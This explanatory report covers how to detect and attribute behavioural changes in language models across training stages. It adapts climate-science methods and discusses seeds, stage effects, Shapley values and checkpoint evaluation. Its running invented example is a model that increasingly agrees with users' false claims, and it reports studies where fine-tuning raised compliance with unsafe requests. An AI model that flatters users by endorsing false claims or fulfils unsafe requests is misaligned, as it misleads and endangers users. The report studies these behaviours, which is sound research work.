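# Detecting and attributing behavioural change in AI models across successive fine-tuning stages

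## Training stages, and what it means to detect and attribute a change

Developers train language models in stages, each with its own data and objective, and a model's values or abilities may shift at any stage. Detecting a change means showing that a model behaves differently from an earlier version by more than the chance differences between training runs would produce. Attributing the change means estimating how much each part of the training contributed to it. Both terms come from climate science, where researchers have long faced the similar problem of explaining global warming when it has several possible causes.

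### The stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable values, often many billions of them, called weights. It turns a text into probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve a score, called the objective, and developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as they go. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six openly released models, describes the general scheme, in which every stage starts from the checkpoint that the previous stage produced. This is largely why attribution is difficult, since the effect of a late stage can depend on what the earlier ones did to the weights.

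*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient example because it documents a 32-billion-parameter model stage by stage, with the data and checkpoints. Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the model to predict the next token in about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. Midtraining keeps that objective but narrows the data to 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, with some instructions and worked reasoning deliberately mixed in. Training on a further 100 billion tokens, many from long documents, extends the length of text the model can handle. The result is the base model, which continues text well but has not yet been trained specifically to be an assistant.

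The model's post-training has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on about 2.25 million prompts with finished answers, and the objective is still to predict the next token. Other language models wrote most of those answers, so the model could pick up their traits at this stage. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a checker scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Each stage produces a checkpoint.

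Ettinger and colleagues' scores for these checkpoints show why the intermediate ones matter. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, the model scored 69.1 after SFT, 78.6 after DPO and 74.2 after RL. When the team later prolonged the RL stage, the score fell back to 69.1. Comparing only the SFT and final checkpoints would therefore show no change in the score, even though DPO had raised it and RL had lowered it. Over the same checkpoints, the safety score rose from 64.8 to 83.6, with most of the increase during the prolonged RL.

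Training stages have no standard order. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study that follows changes through the checkpoints of several open models, lists SFT, DPO and RL for OLMo 2, but SFT, RL, DPO and a final alignment stage for Apertus 1.5. One line of Olmo 3 models goes from the base model to RL with no SFT at all. The stages of the largest K2-Horizon model don't form a simple chain. Its RL stage consisted of five separate runs from one midtraining checkpoint, each for a different domain. The developers merged the weights of the five resulting models into a single model, and only then applied SFT.

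Order also affects results. Ettinger and colleagues found that RL brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT. So part of RL's effect on that model is an interaction, meaning that it appears only in combination with DPO.

Outsiders can study changes between training stages only where developers release the intermediate checkpoints. The K2 Team released 380 of them, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release for a smaller model. Many developers release only the final model.

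### Seeds and runs

A training recipe leaves some choices to chance, and a number called the seed fixes them. A run is one complete execution of the recipe, which produces one model. In pretraining, the main random choices are the starting weights and the order of the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measures the effect of each on a small model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the final loss (the error in predicting the next token) was 0.0082 across five models with both choices varied, 0.0076 across five with only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 across five with only the data order varied. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would have given about 0.0105. Five models are too few to measure a spread precisely, but the figures fit the view that one small disturbance of any kind is enough to produce most of the variation.

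*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) tested that view directly. The researchers trained a network up to a chosen moment, made two copies, altered one slightly, and then trained both on identical data in identical order. This removed chance, so any divergence had to come from the alteration. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions, but later it was not. Networks that had already been through pretraining were orders of magnitude more stable, which should make the later stages easier to study, though in some cases more pretraining made a language model less stable. These results concern weights, losses and internal representations, and two models can differ in all of those and still behave much alike.

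How similar two training runs are depends on what one measures. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in seed. The probabilities first became more similar, then diverged sharply. In the larger models they slowly converged again, but in the smaller ones they never did. The models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones. Uncommon behaviours may likewise vary most from run to run, but this is a guess from word statistics. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty pretraining runs, found that language modelling was largely stable across seeds over pretraining as a whole, with a few outlying runs.

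Fine-tuning starts from the previous checkpoint's weights, so the seed mostly determines the order of the examples and the initial values of any newly added weights. RL adds more randomness because the model trains on answers that it samples itself. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers seldom compare several fine-tuning seeds, because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

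Repeating the same fine-tuning with a different random seed can produce a model that behaves quite differently. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data five times each, changing only the seed, and tested every resulting model on 440 unsafe requests. The largest gap was in a model with one billion parameters, which fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests depending on the seed. Some of that gap may come from randomness in generating the answers, but a developer with only one of those runs could not have known where in the range it fell.

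### An invented case

Suppose a developer releases model B as the successor to model A, and users complain that B agrees with them when they are wrong. Testers put 1,000 false claims to each model. A agrees with 120 of them and B with 180. Between the releases, the developer changed the midtraining data, the SFT conversations, the preference pairs (which now come from a different group of annotators) and the length of the RL stage.

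This result would be significant under an ordinary test for the difference between two proportions, but the test would show only that these two checkpoints differ on claims of this kind. It would not show whether another run of A's old recipe, with a new seed, would agree with 120 claims again or with 170. The six-point gap is smaller than the nine-point gap that Fraser and colleagues saw between seeds, though they studied a different behaviour in a much smaller model.

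If the rise is real, we still need to work out which of the four changes caused it. Each is a plausible cause. For example, the new annotators may have preferred agreeable answers, or the new conversations may have been more deferential. Two of the changes may have caused the rise only in combination. One may have reduced the agreement while another raised it by more.

### One Earth, several causes

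Climate scientists face this problem with only one observed Earth, which they cannot restart. Several outside influences, called forcings, act on it at once. Greenhouse gases warm it, most other human emissions on balance cool it, and volcanic dust and variations in the sun also affect it. The climate also fluctuates when no forcing changes. This internal variability arises because the climate is chaotic, meaning that a very small difference in its state can grow into a large one later.

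*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) illustrates what an answer looks like. The table shows its estimates for the 2016–2025 average relative to 1850–1900.

| Component | Best estimate (°C) | Range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed warming | 1.26 | 1.13 to 1.36 |
| All human influence | 1.24 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Greenhouse gases | 1.52 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Other human forcings | −0.28 | −0.8 to 0.1 |
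| Natural forcings | 0.04 | −0.1 to 0.2 |

Greenhouse gases alone account for more warming than was observed, because other emissions offset some of their effect. The uncertainty range for warming from greenhouse gases is also nearly twice as wide as the range for all human influence combined. Stronger warming from the gases and stronger cooling from the other emissions would give almost the same total, so the total is easier to establish than its parts. Similarly, the combined effect of four changes to a training recipe is likely to be easier to establish than the effect of each change.

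The definitions of detection and attribution come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. *Annex VII* (2021), the glossary of the IPCC's sixth assessment, defines detection as demonstrating that the climate, or a system the climate affects, has changed "in some defined statistical sense", without giving a reason for the change. A change is detected if internal variability alone would be unlikely to produce it, for example with a probability below 10%. Attribution means working out how much each of several causes contributed to a change or an event, and stating how confident one is in the answer. The wording is almost unchanged from the IPCC's *Expert Meeting on Detection and Attribution Related to Anthropogenic Climate Change* (2010), whose guidance adds that attribution requires a detected change, either in the variable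 itself or in one closely associated with it.

Attribution depends on detection, but not the reverse. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) states, "Detection does not imply attribution". Detection compares a change with the fluctuations that would occur anyway, without considering any candidate cause. In the invented case, the comparison would give the same result whether the annotators or the longer RL caused the change. Rejecting chance therefore leaves all four changes as possible causes, along with causes that nobody has listed.

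The 2010 guidance defines a confounding factor as an influence that a study's design leaves out, and it shows how to deal with one using the example of forest fires in Canada. A study had found an effect of human-induced climate change on the area burnt, which had increased. Satellites might have improved the reporting of fires, but the main increase came after satellite observation began. People might have started more fires, but lightning accounts for about 85% of the area burnt. For models A and B, a comparable confounding factor would be a change in the standing instructions that precede each conversation, which could make B more agreeable even if training had no effect.

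Failing to detect a change is also weak evidence that none occurred. The 2007 report notes that the response may be small compared with the internal variability, or the measure may be insensitive to it. For example, more rain in some regions and less in others can leave the global average almost unchanged. The report also warns of selection bias. When people ask about a drought because it is severe, the same observations are a poor test of whether it was unusual. The developer of model B is in a similar position, having looked at agreement because users had complained about it.

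### Experiments that a developer can run

According to the 2007 report, "unequivocal attribution would require controlled experimentation with the climate system", which is impossible. Climate scientists settle for showing that the change is consistent with the expected response to all the forcings combined, and inconsistent with plausible explanations that leave out an important forcing. They usually check this with a regression that fits the pattern of change expected from each forcing to the observations.

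Unlike a climate scientist, who cannot rerun the past, a developer can train the model again with one cause removed. Fraser and colleagues did this on a small scale. They had found that harmless instruction data made their models less safe with every seed, and they wanted to know whether the content of the data or the process of fine-tuning was responsible. They kept the questions, replaced the answers with ones that the one-billion-parameter model had written itself, and fine-tuned that model again with five seeds. Harmfulness was much lower than with the original answers, so most of the damage came from the content.

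In the analogy with climate science, a training stage, or a change to one, corresponds to a forcing. The spread among runs with different seeds corresponds to internal variability, and the released model to the observed Earth. No published study appears to apply the whole climate procedure to language-model training, so this report adapts it, using published definitions and results from each field. The analogy is imperfect, partly because forcings act on the Earth simultaneously, while training stages follow one another.

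Cost limits how often a developer can repeat a training stage. Ettinger and colleagues put the full training of their 32-billion-parameter model at about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Base training took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine. At the same rate, their run times imply a cost of nearly $2 million for the initial pretraining and about $18,000 for a single SFT run. Many laboratories could therefore afford ten SFT runs with different seeds, but very few could afford ten pretraining runs. Testing an early change costs even more than these figures suggest, because every later stage starts from the checkpoint before it. To see what the new midtraining data did to model B, the developer would have to repeat SFT, DPO and RL as well.

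## Stating which change and which comparison is meant

Before retraining anything, the developer of model B has to decide what "which stage caused it?" means. The answer depends on what the developer compares the final model with, and several reasonable comparisons give different numbers for the same model. The developer also has to state which model the change is measured from. Models A and B both went through every stage, so the change between them comes from new versions of the stages. The change from a base model to the finished assistant comes from the stages themselves. This second case is simpler, but the same arithmetic covers both.

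### One example, several comparisons

In an invented example, a base model can go through two later stages, SFT and preference optimisation. The developer trains every combination and measures how often each model agrees with false claims. For now, we assume the figures contain no noise.

| Training after the base model | Agrees with false claims |
|---|---|
| Neither stage | 10% |
| SFT only | 14% |
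| Preference optimisation only | 12% |
| SFT, then preference optimisation | 30% |

The two stages together raise the rate by 20 points. The easiest way to divide this increase between them is to compare successive checkpoints, since normal training already produces them. The rate rises by 4 points during SFT and by 16 during preference optimisation. Such differences always add up to the total, and they show when the behaviour appeared. But the 4 points measure the effect of SFT immediately after that stage, and later training can amplify or erase that effect.

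Another comparison is the stage effect, which *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines as the final model's behaviour minus the behaviour of a model that skipped the stage's updates but went through all the other steps. Without SFT the final rate would be 12% instead of 30%, so the stage effect of SFT is 18 points. Without preference optimisation the final rate would be 14%, so the stage effect of preference optimisation is 16 points. For the last stage, the stage effect equals the checkpoint difference, because no training follows. For SFT the two differ by 14 points.

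Stage effects need not add up to the total. In the example they sum to 34 points, although the rate rose by only 20, and an engineer who subtracted both from 30% would predict a rate of −4%. The excess is the interaction. SFT alone adds 4 points and preference optimisation alone adds 2, so only the combination accounts for the other 14 of the 20:

interaction = 30 − 14 − 12 + 10 = 14

Both stage effects include these 14 points, since removing either stage removes them.

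There is good reason to expect interactions. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), SFT commonly establishes useful behaviour, and preference optimisation then adjusts the ranking and style of answers the model can already produce. In the invented case, SFT may have taught the model polite ways of giving in, which preference optimisation then made common. The same preference data would have had little to reinforce in the base model.

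The size of an interaction depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or as ratios. Suppose each of two stages alone doubled a rate of 10%, and both together raised it to 40%. The interaction is 10 percentage points, but there is none in ratios, because doubling twice gives 40%. In the main example, the stages alone multiply the rate by 1.4 and 1.2. Without an interaction in ratios, the combination would give about 17%, so an interaction remains on either scale.

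A developer can also keep the stage and replace its data. Suppose the developer reruns SFT with the same questions but plainer answers, repeats preference optimisation, and gets 22%. The original answers then account for 8 of SFT's 18 points. The other 10 come from doing SFT at all, for example from learning the format of a conversation. Fraser and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they substituted answers the model had written itself. The result depends on the replacement data, so anyone who publishes it should describe that data. Replacement is the natural comparison for models A and B, since the developer doesn't plan to drop SFT and only wants to know what effect the new conversations had.

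### Dividing the interaction between the stages

Sometimes people want to divide all 20 points, including the interaction, between the stages. Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 that can do this. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the value of a player in a cooperative game as the player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random. This Shapley value is the average amount the player adds on joining the players before it, with every possible order of the players counted equally.

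With two stages there are two orders. SFT adds 4 points if it joins first and 18 if it joins second, while preference optimisation adds 2 or 16:

SFT: (4 + 18) / 2 = 11

preference optimisation: (2 + 16) / 2 = 9

Each stage's share is therefore its effect alone plus half of the interaction. The orders in this calculation are only the orders in which stages are added to a list, and the model with both stages always goes through SFT first. Training in the reverse order would produce a fifth model, which might be very different. *SRFT* (2025), for instance, concludes that SFT followed by RL suits reasoning better than RL followed by SFT.

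| Comparison | SFT | Preference optimisation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive checkpoints | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Skipping the stage | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| Shapley value | 11 | 9 | 20 |

Preference optimisation looks four times as important as SFT in the first row and slightly less important in the other two.

With n stages, a comparison in which k other stages are present gets the weight k!(n − k − 1)!/n!. The calculation needs the result of every combination, so the four changes between models A and B require 16 recipes. *Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that the resulting shares are guaranteed to have. The shares add up to the total. A contribution that never changes the result gets nothing, and two that always make the same difference get equal shares. If the outcome is a weighted sum of several measures, the shares are the same weighted sum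 of the shares for each measure. No other rule has all four properties.

Climate scientists have had the same problem with their simulations. Lunt, Chandan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-variate factorisation of numerical simulations*, discuss how much of the warmth of the Pliocene, about three million years ago, came from carbon dioxide and how much from smaller ice sheets. If one changes the two in a climate model one after the other, as with successive checkpoints, the effect attributed to each depends on which is changed first. Reporting each effect alone, plus an interaction, removes the dependence on order, but the numbers change if one starts from the Pliocene and works back to the pre-industrial climate. (For training, working back from the final model gives the stage effects.) Averaging each factor's effect over both orders avoids both problems.

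Lunt and colleagues show that with three or more causes, estimating each cause's effect as a plain average of all the comparisons that change only that cause gives effects that no longer add up to the total. Averaging over all the orders in which the causes can be changed one at a time gives effects that do add up, and the weights they derive for this average are the same as Shapley's. However, they assume that each simulation has negligible uncertainty, and training runs are much noisier.

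The Shapley value has weaknesses too, since it can be the same in opposite situations. Suppose that in one case either stage alone raises the rate from 10% to 30%, and both together also give 30%. In another case, the rate stays at 10% unless both stages are present, when it rises to 30%. Each stage has a Shapley value of 10 percentage points in both cases. In the first, each stage effect is zero and the interaction is −20 points, so an engineer who skipped one stage at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. In the second, each stage effect is 20 points and the interaction is +20. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) treats the same pair of cases using a forest fire, lightning and a dropped match. The lightning and the match count as causes whether either would have been enough or the fire needed both, and only a further notion of responsibility separates the cases. For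 training stages, publishing the interaction next to the Shapley values distinguishes them.

Zheng and colleagues object instead that the calculation uses combinations that the real pipeline never ran. In their example, the pipeline uses the same data at two successive stages, adding 5 units of performance at the first and 1 at the second. If the second stage would also have added 5 to the untrained starting model, the Shapley value credits each stage with 3. They consider this a misallocation because the pipeline never trained that starting model on the second dataset. Their alternative averages only over orders that keep the pipeline's stages in sequence. With one dataset per stage, only one such order exists, so the result is the differences in performance between successive checkpoints.

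This rule is reasonable for their purpose of paying the suppliers of data and services. It has a serious drawback for explaining a harmful behaviour, because it attributes the whole interaction between stages to the later stage. In the main example, 14 of the 16 points that it attributes to preference optimisation would not have appeared without SFT.

### The engineer and the auditor

In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, Dawid (2014) separates two problems that people often treat as one. The first, which Dawid calls the effects of causes, is to predict what an intervention will do. The second, the causes of effects, is to judge what produced an outcome that has already occurred, as courts do when they assign blame. Dawid thinks the second problem needs some form of counterfactual reasoning, and that people have underestimated how hard it is to model well.

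An engineer who wants to make the next model less agreeable has the first problem. The stage effects are useful here, and the effects of replacing data are better, because each predicts the result of a change the engineer could make. The Shapley value of 11 points doesn't match any option in the example, and skipping SFT lowers the rate by 18 points. The checkpoint differences would also mislead the engineer, because they make SFT look as if it hardly matters, when dropping it would reduce the rate slightly more than dropping preference optimisation.

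An auditor faces the second problem when dividing responsibility between the team that wrote the conversations and the team that collected the preferences. The shares should add up to the total, and neither team should be assigned the whole interaction just because its work came later. The Shapley value is a natural candidate because it meets both requirements, but its equal split of the interaction is a convention. If one team had known what the other was going to do, the auditor might reasonably hold it responsible for more than half of the interaction, and the four percentages are not enough to decide this.

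*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) notes that forward-looking decisions rest on the assumption that causal relationships will stay the same. The engineer therefore needs a result that will hold in the next training run, with a new seed, whereas the auditor is usually concerned with one model that has already been released.

### One model or the average of many

Without the assumption that the four percentages contain no noise, each could be the result of a single run or the average over many runs of the same recipe. The effect of a stage on one model is the difference between that model and another trained with the same random choices but without the stage. The average effect is the mean of these differences over many seeds, which equals the difference between the average with the stage and the average without it.

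Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, explain why the distinction matters for predicting how a change of data will affect a model. If training involves chance, the expected squared error of any prediction has two parts:

expected error = (prediction − average behaviour)² + variance between runs

A better method can reduce the first part but not the second, because the data cannot explain a difference between two models trained on identical data. Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second part by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, so the question becomes one about a specific model.

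The average effect across training runs can differ considerably from the effect for one particular model. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to respond to one nonsense word with another, using a short SFT warm-up followed by RL with a bonus for some of the answers that contained the second word. Retraining without the answers that had earned the bonus lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. The average drop is about 27 points, but the drop for the second seed's model is 15. Each rate comes from only 20 test prompts, so 15 points is three responses, and part of the spread may be measurement noise. In a closely related setup, three runs with identical settings produced the behaviour on 100%, 40% and 70% of the prompts.

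The average over seeds is usually the better guide for the engineer. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* compared models fine-tuned on the same data with three random seeds, and found that their cognitive-bias scores varied moderately between seeds. The averages over seeds correlated strongly with the scores of the original fine-tuned models, so averaging revealed a pattern that was partly obscured in single runs.

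But averaging also discards information. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat the details of each seed as noise. This would be a poor choice for an auditor if the released model is the one run in ten that turned out badly. They add that methods that retrain on reshuffled data measure something different from methods that hold one run fixed, and that researchers often confuse the two in published work.

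An effect on the recipe itself may also leave the average unchanged. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) study how data affect the distribution of results over training runs, and identify training examples that change it drastically without necessarily changing the mean. For instance, a new SFT dataset could leave the average rate of agreement at 30% while widening the range across runs from 28–32% to 10–50%. This matters to a developer who trains and releases a single model, because that model's rate could fall anywhere in the wider range.

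The effect on one model is hard to interpret because a difference between two runs with the same seed may only reflect the sensitivity to tiny alterations that Kwok and colleagues found. If so, almost any other alteration might have produced a difference of similar size. One way to check is to make an irrelevant alteration of the same size. When Nautiyal removed an equal number of randomly chosen other answers, the behaviour did not change on any of the three seeds. This is good evidence that the drops of 15 to 35 points came from removing the rewarded answers in particular.

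### When later data depend on an earlier stage

Skipping a stage has a clear meaning only if the later stages would still use the same data, and often they would not. RL trains the model on its own answers, and preference data can depend on the model too. In the standard pipeline that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, people rank responses generated by the SFT model, so those responses would not exist if SFT were skipped.

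Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two ways of handling the data that come after a model is altered, called replay and recollection. Replay trains the altered model on the recorded later data, while recollection lets it produce new data from that point on. The two are equivalent if the later data come from a fixed outside source. Zhang and colleagues' definition of a stage effect corresponds to replay because it keeps the later updates on their original batches of data.

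In the invented example, suppose that the 12% for preference optimisation alone came from replay, with pairs of answers that the SFT model had written. The developer then repeats the experiment with pairs written by the base model and gets 20%, perhaps because many of these answers are so poor that the annotators simply choose the more agreeable one. The stage effect of SFT falls from 18 points to 10, and the interaction falls from 14 to 6. The Shapley value for SFT falls from 11 to 7 and the value for preference optimisation rises from 9 to 13, so preference optimisation now has the larger share, although the released model is the same.

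Both versions are legitimate. Replay measures only SFT's effect on the weights, while re-collection also includes its effect on the later data. An engineer who plans to drop SFT should use re-collection, because they will have to train the next model on new pairs.

Rege proves that the effects under replay and recollection can have opposite signs, even for a very simple learner that chooses between two options twice. Replay would then make a piece of training look harmful when its full effect was beneficial, or the reverse. Rege also proves that, in general, recorded data are not enough to determine the effect under recollection, even if one knows how the learner would respond to every possible sequence of later data, because they do not show how the later data would have changed.

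An exception arises when the learner affects later data only through its own choices and the probabilities of those choices are known. One can then reweight the recorded data to represent what the altered learner would have produced. RL with a fixed list of prompts and an automatic checker nearly meets these conditions. But the recorded run must have had some chance of producing the answers the altered learner would give, and Rege's analysis covers only a change in the weight of a single training event. Skipping a whole stage changes the model's answers far more, so the recorded answers would probably be a poor substitute and the developer would have to generate new ones. For small changes, a low learning rate also helps, because under certain conditions the gap between replaying recorded data and collecting new data shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

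People's decisions can also depend on earlier stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that production teams repeatedly update their preference data, test prompts and reward models. A team that had skipped SFT might have noticed the poor answers and prolonged RL to compensate. The analyst has to say whether the comparison holds such decisions fixed. A middle course, similar to one that Rege analyses, is to let later data adapt for a limited number of rounds and then follow their original pattern. For a training pipeline, this could mean collecting new preference pairs but keeping the RL stage's original prompts and length.

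Rege argues that to specify an attribution method fully, one must fix what is altered, what happens to the later data, and which outcome is measured. For training stages, one must also choose between a single model and an average over many runs. The developer of model B might therefore ask how much lower the average rate of agreement with the 1,000 false claims would be, over many runs of B's recipe, if SFT had used A's conversations, the same annotators had ranked new answers from the resulting model, and RL had run for the same number of steps.

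## Measuring behaviour at every checkpoint

To follow the change in model B, the developer must measure its rate of agreement at every checkpoint, from the base model to the released one. This rate alone is rarely enough, because a stage that makes a model more agreeable may also make it wordier or less cautious, and either could explain part of the change. Researchers therefore score each checkpoint on many measures. These scores form the checkpoint's behaviour vector, and subtracting it from the next checkpoint's vector gives the change over the stage between them.

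The subtraction makes sense only if each measure tests the same behaviour at both checkpoints. The questions and settings are easy to keep fixed, but it is much harder to ensure that they still test the same behaviour in a model that has changed in other ways.

### One test for every stage

A base model may follow a false claim with another instead of responding to it. If the judge counts this as disagreement, the base model gets a low score for agreeableness, and SFT seems to make the model more agreeable when it has only taught the model to reply. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) adds "Response:" after each question to a base model. This leaves the weights unchanged but doesn't guarantee an answer.

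In *Teaching Claude Why*, a study of how the AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) instead briefly fine-tuned the base model on ordinary conversations before testing it. This makes the answers easier to compare, but the conversations may introduce habits of their own. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a baseline on the same kind of conversations, leaving out only the training under study.

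Most measures also need a judge, usually another language model, to classify the answers. A judge that is too generous by the same amount at every checkpoint does little harm, because the error cancels when one checkpoint's score is subtracted from another's, but an error that grows or shrinks with training remains in the difference. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues found in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) that DPO on Olmo 3's preference data makes a model use more bold text, tables and emojis. If the judge scores heavily formatted answers as more helpful, the score will rise during DPO even if the substance of the answers doesn't change.

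A judge may also favour an option because of its place in the list. Bhatia and colleagues' judge chooses from "support", "neutral" and "oppose", in that order. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) describes four corrections, one of which is to repeat the question with the options in other orders and average the results.

Bhatia and colleagues checked their judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two of them reviewed 100 answers and agreed with it on 92%, and a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same label to 93% of 25,000 answers. But these figures are averages over many models, and the remaining errors may be mostly in one kind of answer, perhaps the kind that a particular stage makes common. Checking a sample from each checkpoint separately would be safer.

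Kutasov and colleagues tried to select good training examples with their preference model, which scores answers during RL, and got worse results than with an ordinary prompted judge. They believe the preference model, like Claude itself at the time, was poorly calibrated on what good behaviour looked like in the situations they were studying. A judge that shares the tested model's faults will tend to miss those faults.

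### Following stances through post-training

Bhatia and colleagues studied when a model acquires its positions on contested questions. They started from 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier dataset, and selected 550 that call for a judgement rather than a fact, with 50 on each of 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At every checkpoint, the model answers each question five times. GPT-4o then estimates the probabilities that each answer supports the topic, is neutral or opposes it. Averaging these probabilities over each topic's questions and answers gives three numbers per topic, so the behaviour vector has 33 entries.

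Two quantities describe how an entry moves during a stage. If v(t) is the average probability of a stance at checkpoint t, and the stage runs from t to t′, then

drift magnitude = v(t′) − v(t)

drift time = (steps until v is within the 95% confidence interval of its extreme value) / (all steps in the stage)

The extreme value is the highest or lowest value of v during the stage. For example, a drift magnitude of 0.38 with a drift time of 0.09 means that the probability rose by 38 percentage points over the stage and was close to its peak after 9% of the steps. Drift time is not very informative when the magnitude is small, because even a flat, noisy curve has a highest point.

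The researchers fine-tuned four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) on each of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, while Alpaca contains instructions and answers generated by a language model. On immigration, the smaller Llama model's neutrality rose by 38 points with WildChat, which was the change with a drift time of 0.09. With Alpaca, its neutrality rose by only 1 point, while its support rose by 15.

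These differences match the training data. GPT-4o classified 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples as supportive. Both datasets were built mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so the stances were unintended. The models scored no worse on standard tests of ability, so damage from training is unlikely to explain why their answers changed.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied three methods of preference optimisation to the SFT models. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a separate reward model on the preference pairs, then uses RL to increase the reward, with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. DPO trains on the pairs directly but also measures probabilities relative to the SFT model. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) doesn't use the SFT model as a reference. It requires only that the better answer be more probable than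 the worse one by a fixed margin, after adjusting for length.

The table shows the changes, in percentage points, after training on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. Each cell gives the change in support, neutrality and opposition, in that order.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5, −5, +1 | +7, −13, +6 | +11, −10, 0 |
| Immigration | +11, −10, 0 | +2, −12, +10 | +18, −17, −1 |
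| Climate change | +20, −18, −1 | +1, −10, +10 | +27, −24, −3 |

All but one of the drift times were between 0.14 and 0.42, so most of the drift came early. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation with popular datasets causes minimal or no drift. This fits PPO on abortion, but not SimPO on climate change, where support rose by 27 points. By comparison, SFT on Alpaca raised support for immigration by 15 points.

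The paper does not report repeating any training run with a different seed. Its confidence intervals therefore cover uncertainty about a single trained model, but not variation between runs. Fraser and colleagues saw gaps of up to nine points between seeds on a different behaviour, so many of the changes in the table could be noise, though the 38-point change during SFT is much harder to explain that way.

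Bhatia and colleagues compared the two answers in each preference pair to find out why preference optimisation had changed so little. Most pairs in UltraFeedback and in HH-RLHF, another public dataset, differed in style, tone or length but hardly in stance. The researchers therefore had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained on these pairs with the supporting answers preferred, and again with the labels reversed.

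On immigration, DPO raised the WildChat-trained Llama model's support by 53 points in the first case and its opposition by 46 in the second. The increases were 15 and 2 points with SimPO, and 0 and 8 with PPO. DPO can therefore change a model's stances substantially when the responses in each preference pair differ in stance.

The researchers also conclude that PPO largely preserves the values from SFT because it penalises moving away from the SFT model. But their full results include a model, trained with SFT on Alpaca, in which PPO with the reversed labels raised opposition to immigration by 37 points, compared with 26 for DPO. The paper prints identical drift magnitudes for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models, so at least one set is probably a misprint, and it is unclear which model this result came from.

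### Ranking the values of Olmo 3

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* covers a wider range of values and follows a released model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which is a smaller relative of the 32-billion-parameter model described earlier. The study tests five checkpoints: the base model, then the model after SFT on worked reasoning, SFT on instructions, DPO and RL.

The test has 43,960 queries, each involving an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as "playfulness & humor" and "mental health sensitivity". For every query, Claude 4 Opus wrote seven sample answers for each of the two values, forming a scale from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. A judge uses these samples to place Olmo's answer on both scales, and the value with the higher position counts as the one Olmo favoured.

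A Bradley–Terry model, which leaderboards also use to rank chatbots, turns these wins into a ranking. It gives each value i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two values of equal strength each win half the time. A difference of 1 in strength gives the stronger value a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. In the version that *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) describes, a tie counts as half a win for each side.

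The 265 values form 34,980 pairs, so each pair is compared little more than once on average. A single comparison is very weak evidence about a pair, but the model also uses indirect evidence. If humour usually beats luxury and luxury usually beats tradition, humour will probably beat tradition too.

This reasoning assumes that the model has one stable order of values. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, whose approach the Olmo study follows, tested this assumption by predicting contests left out of the fit. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 88.1% for xAI's Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing, so a single ranking describes some models much better than others. The wording of a question can also favour one of its two values, so *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* adds a term to its statistical model to account for this.

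Only differences between strengths have meaning. If a training stage made Olmo express all 265 values more strongly by the same amount, the ranking would not change. A value can also rise in the ranking just because others have fallen.

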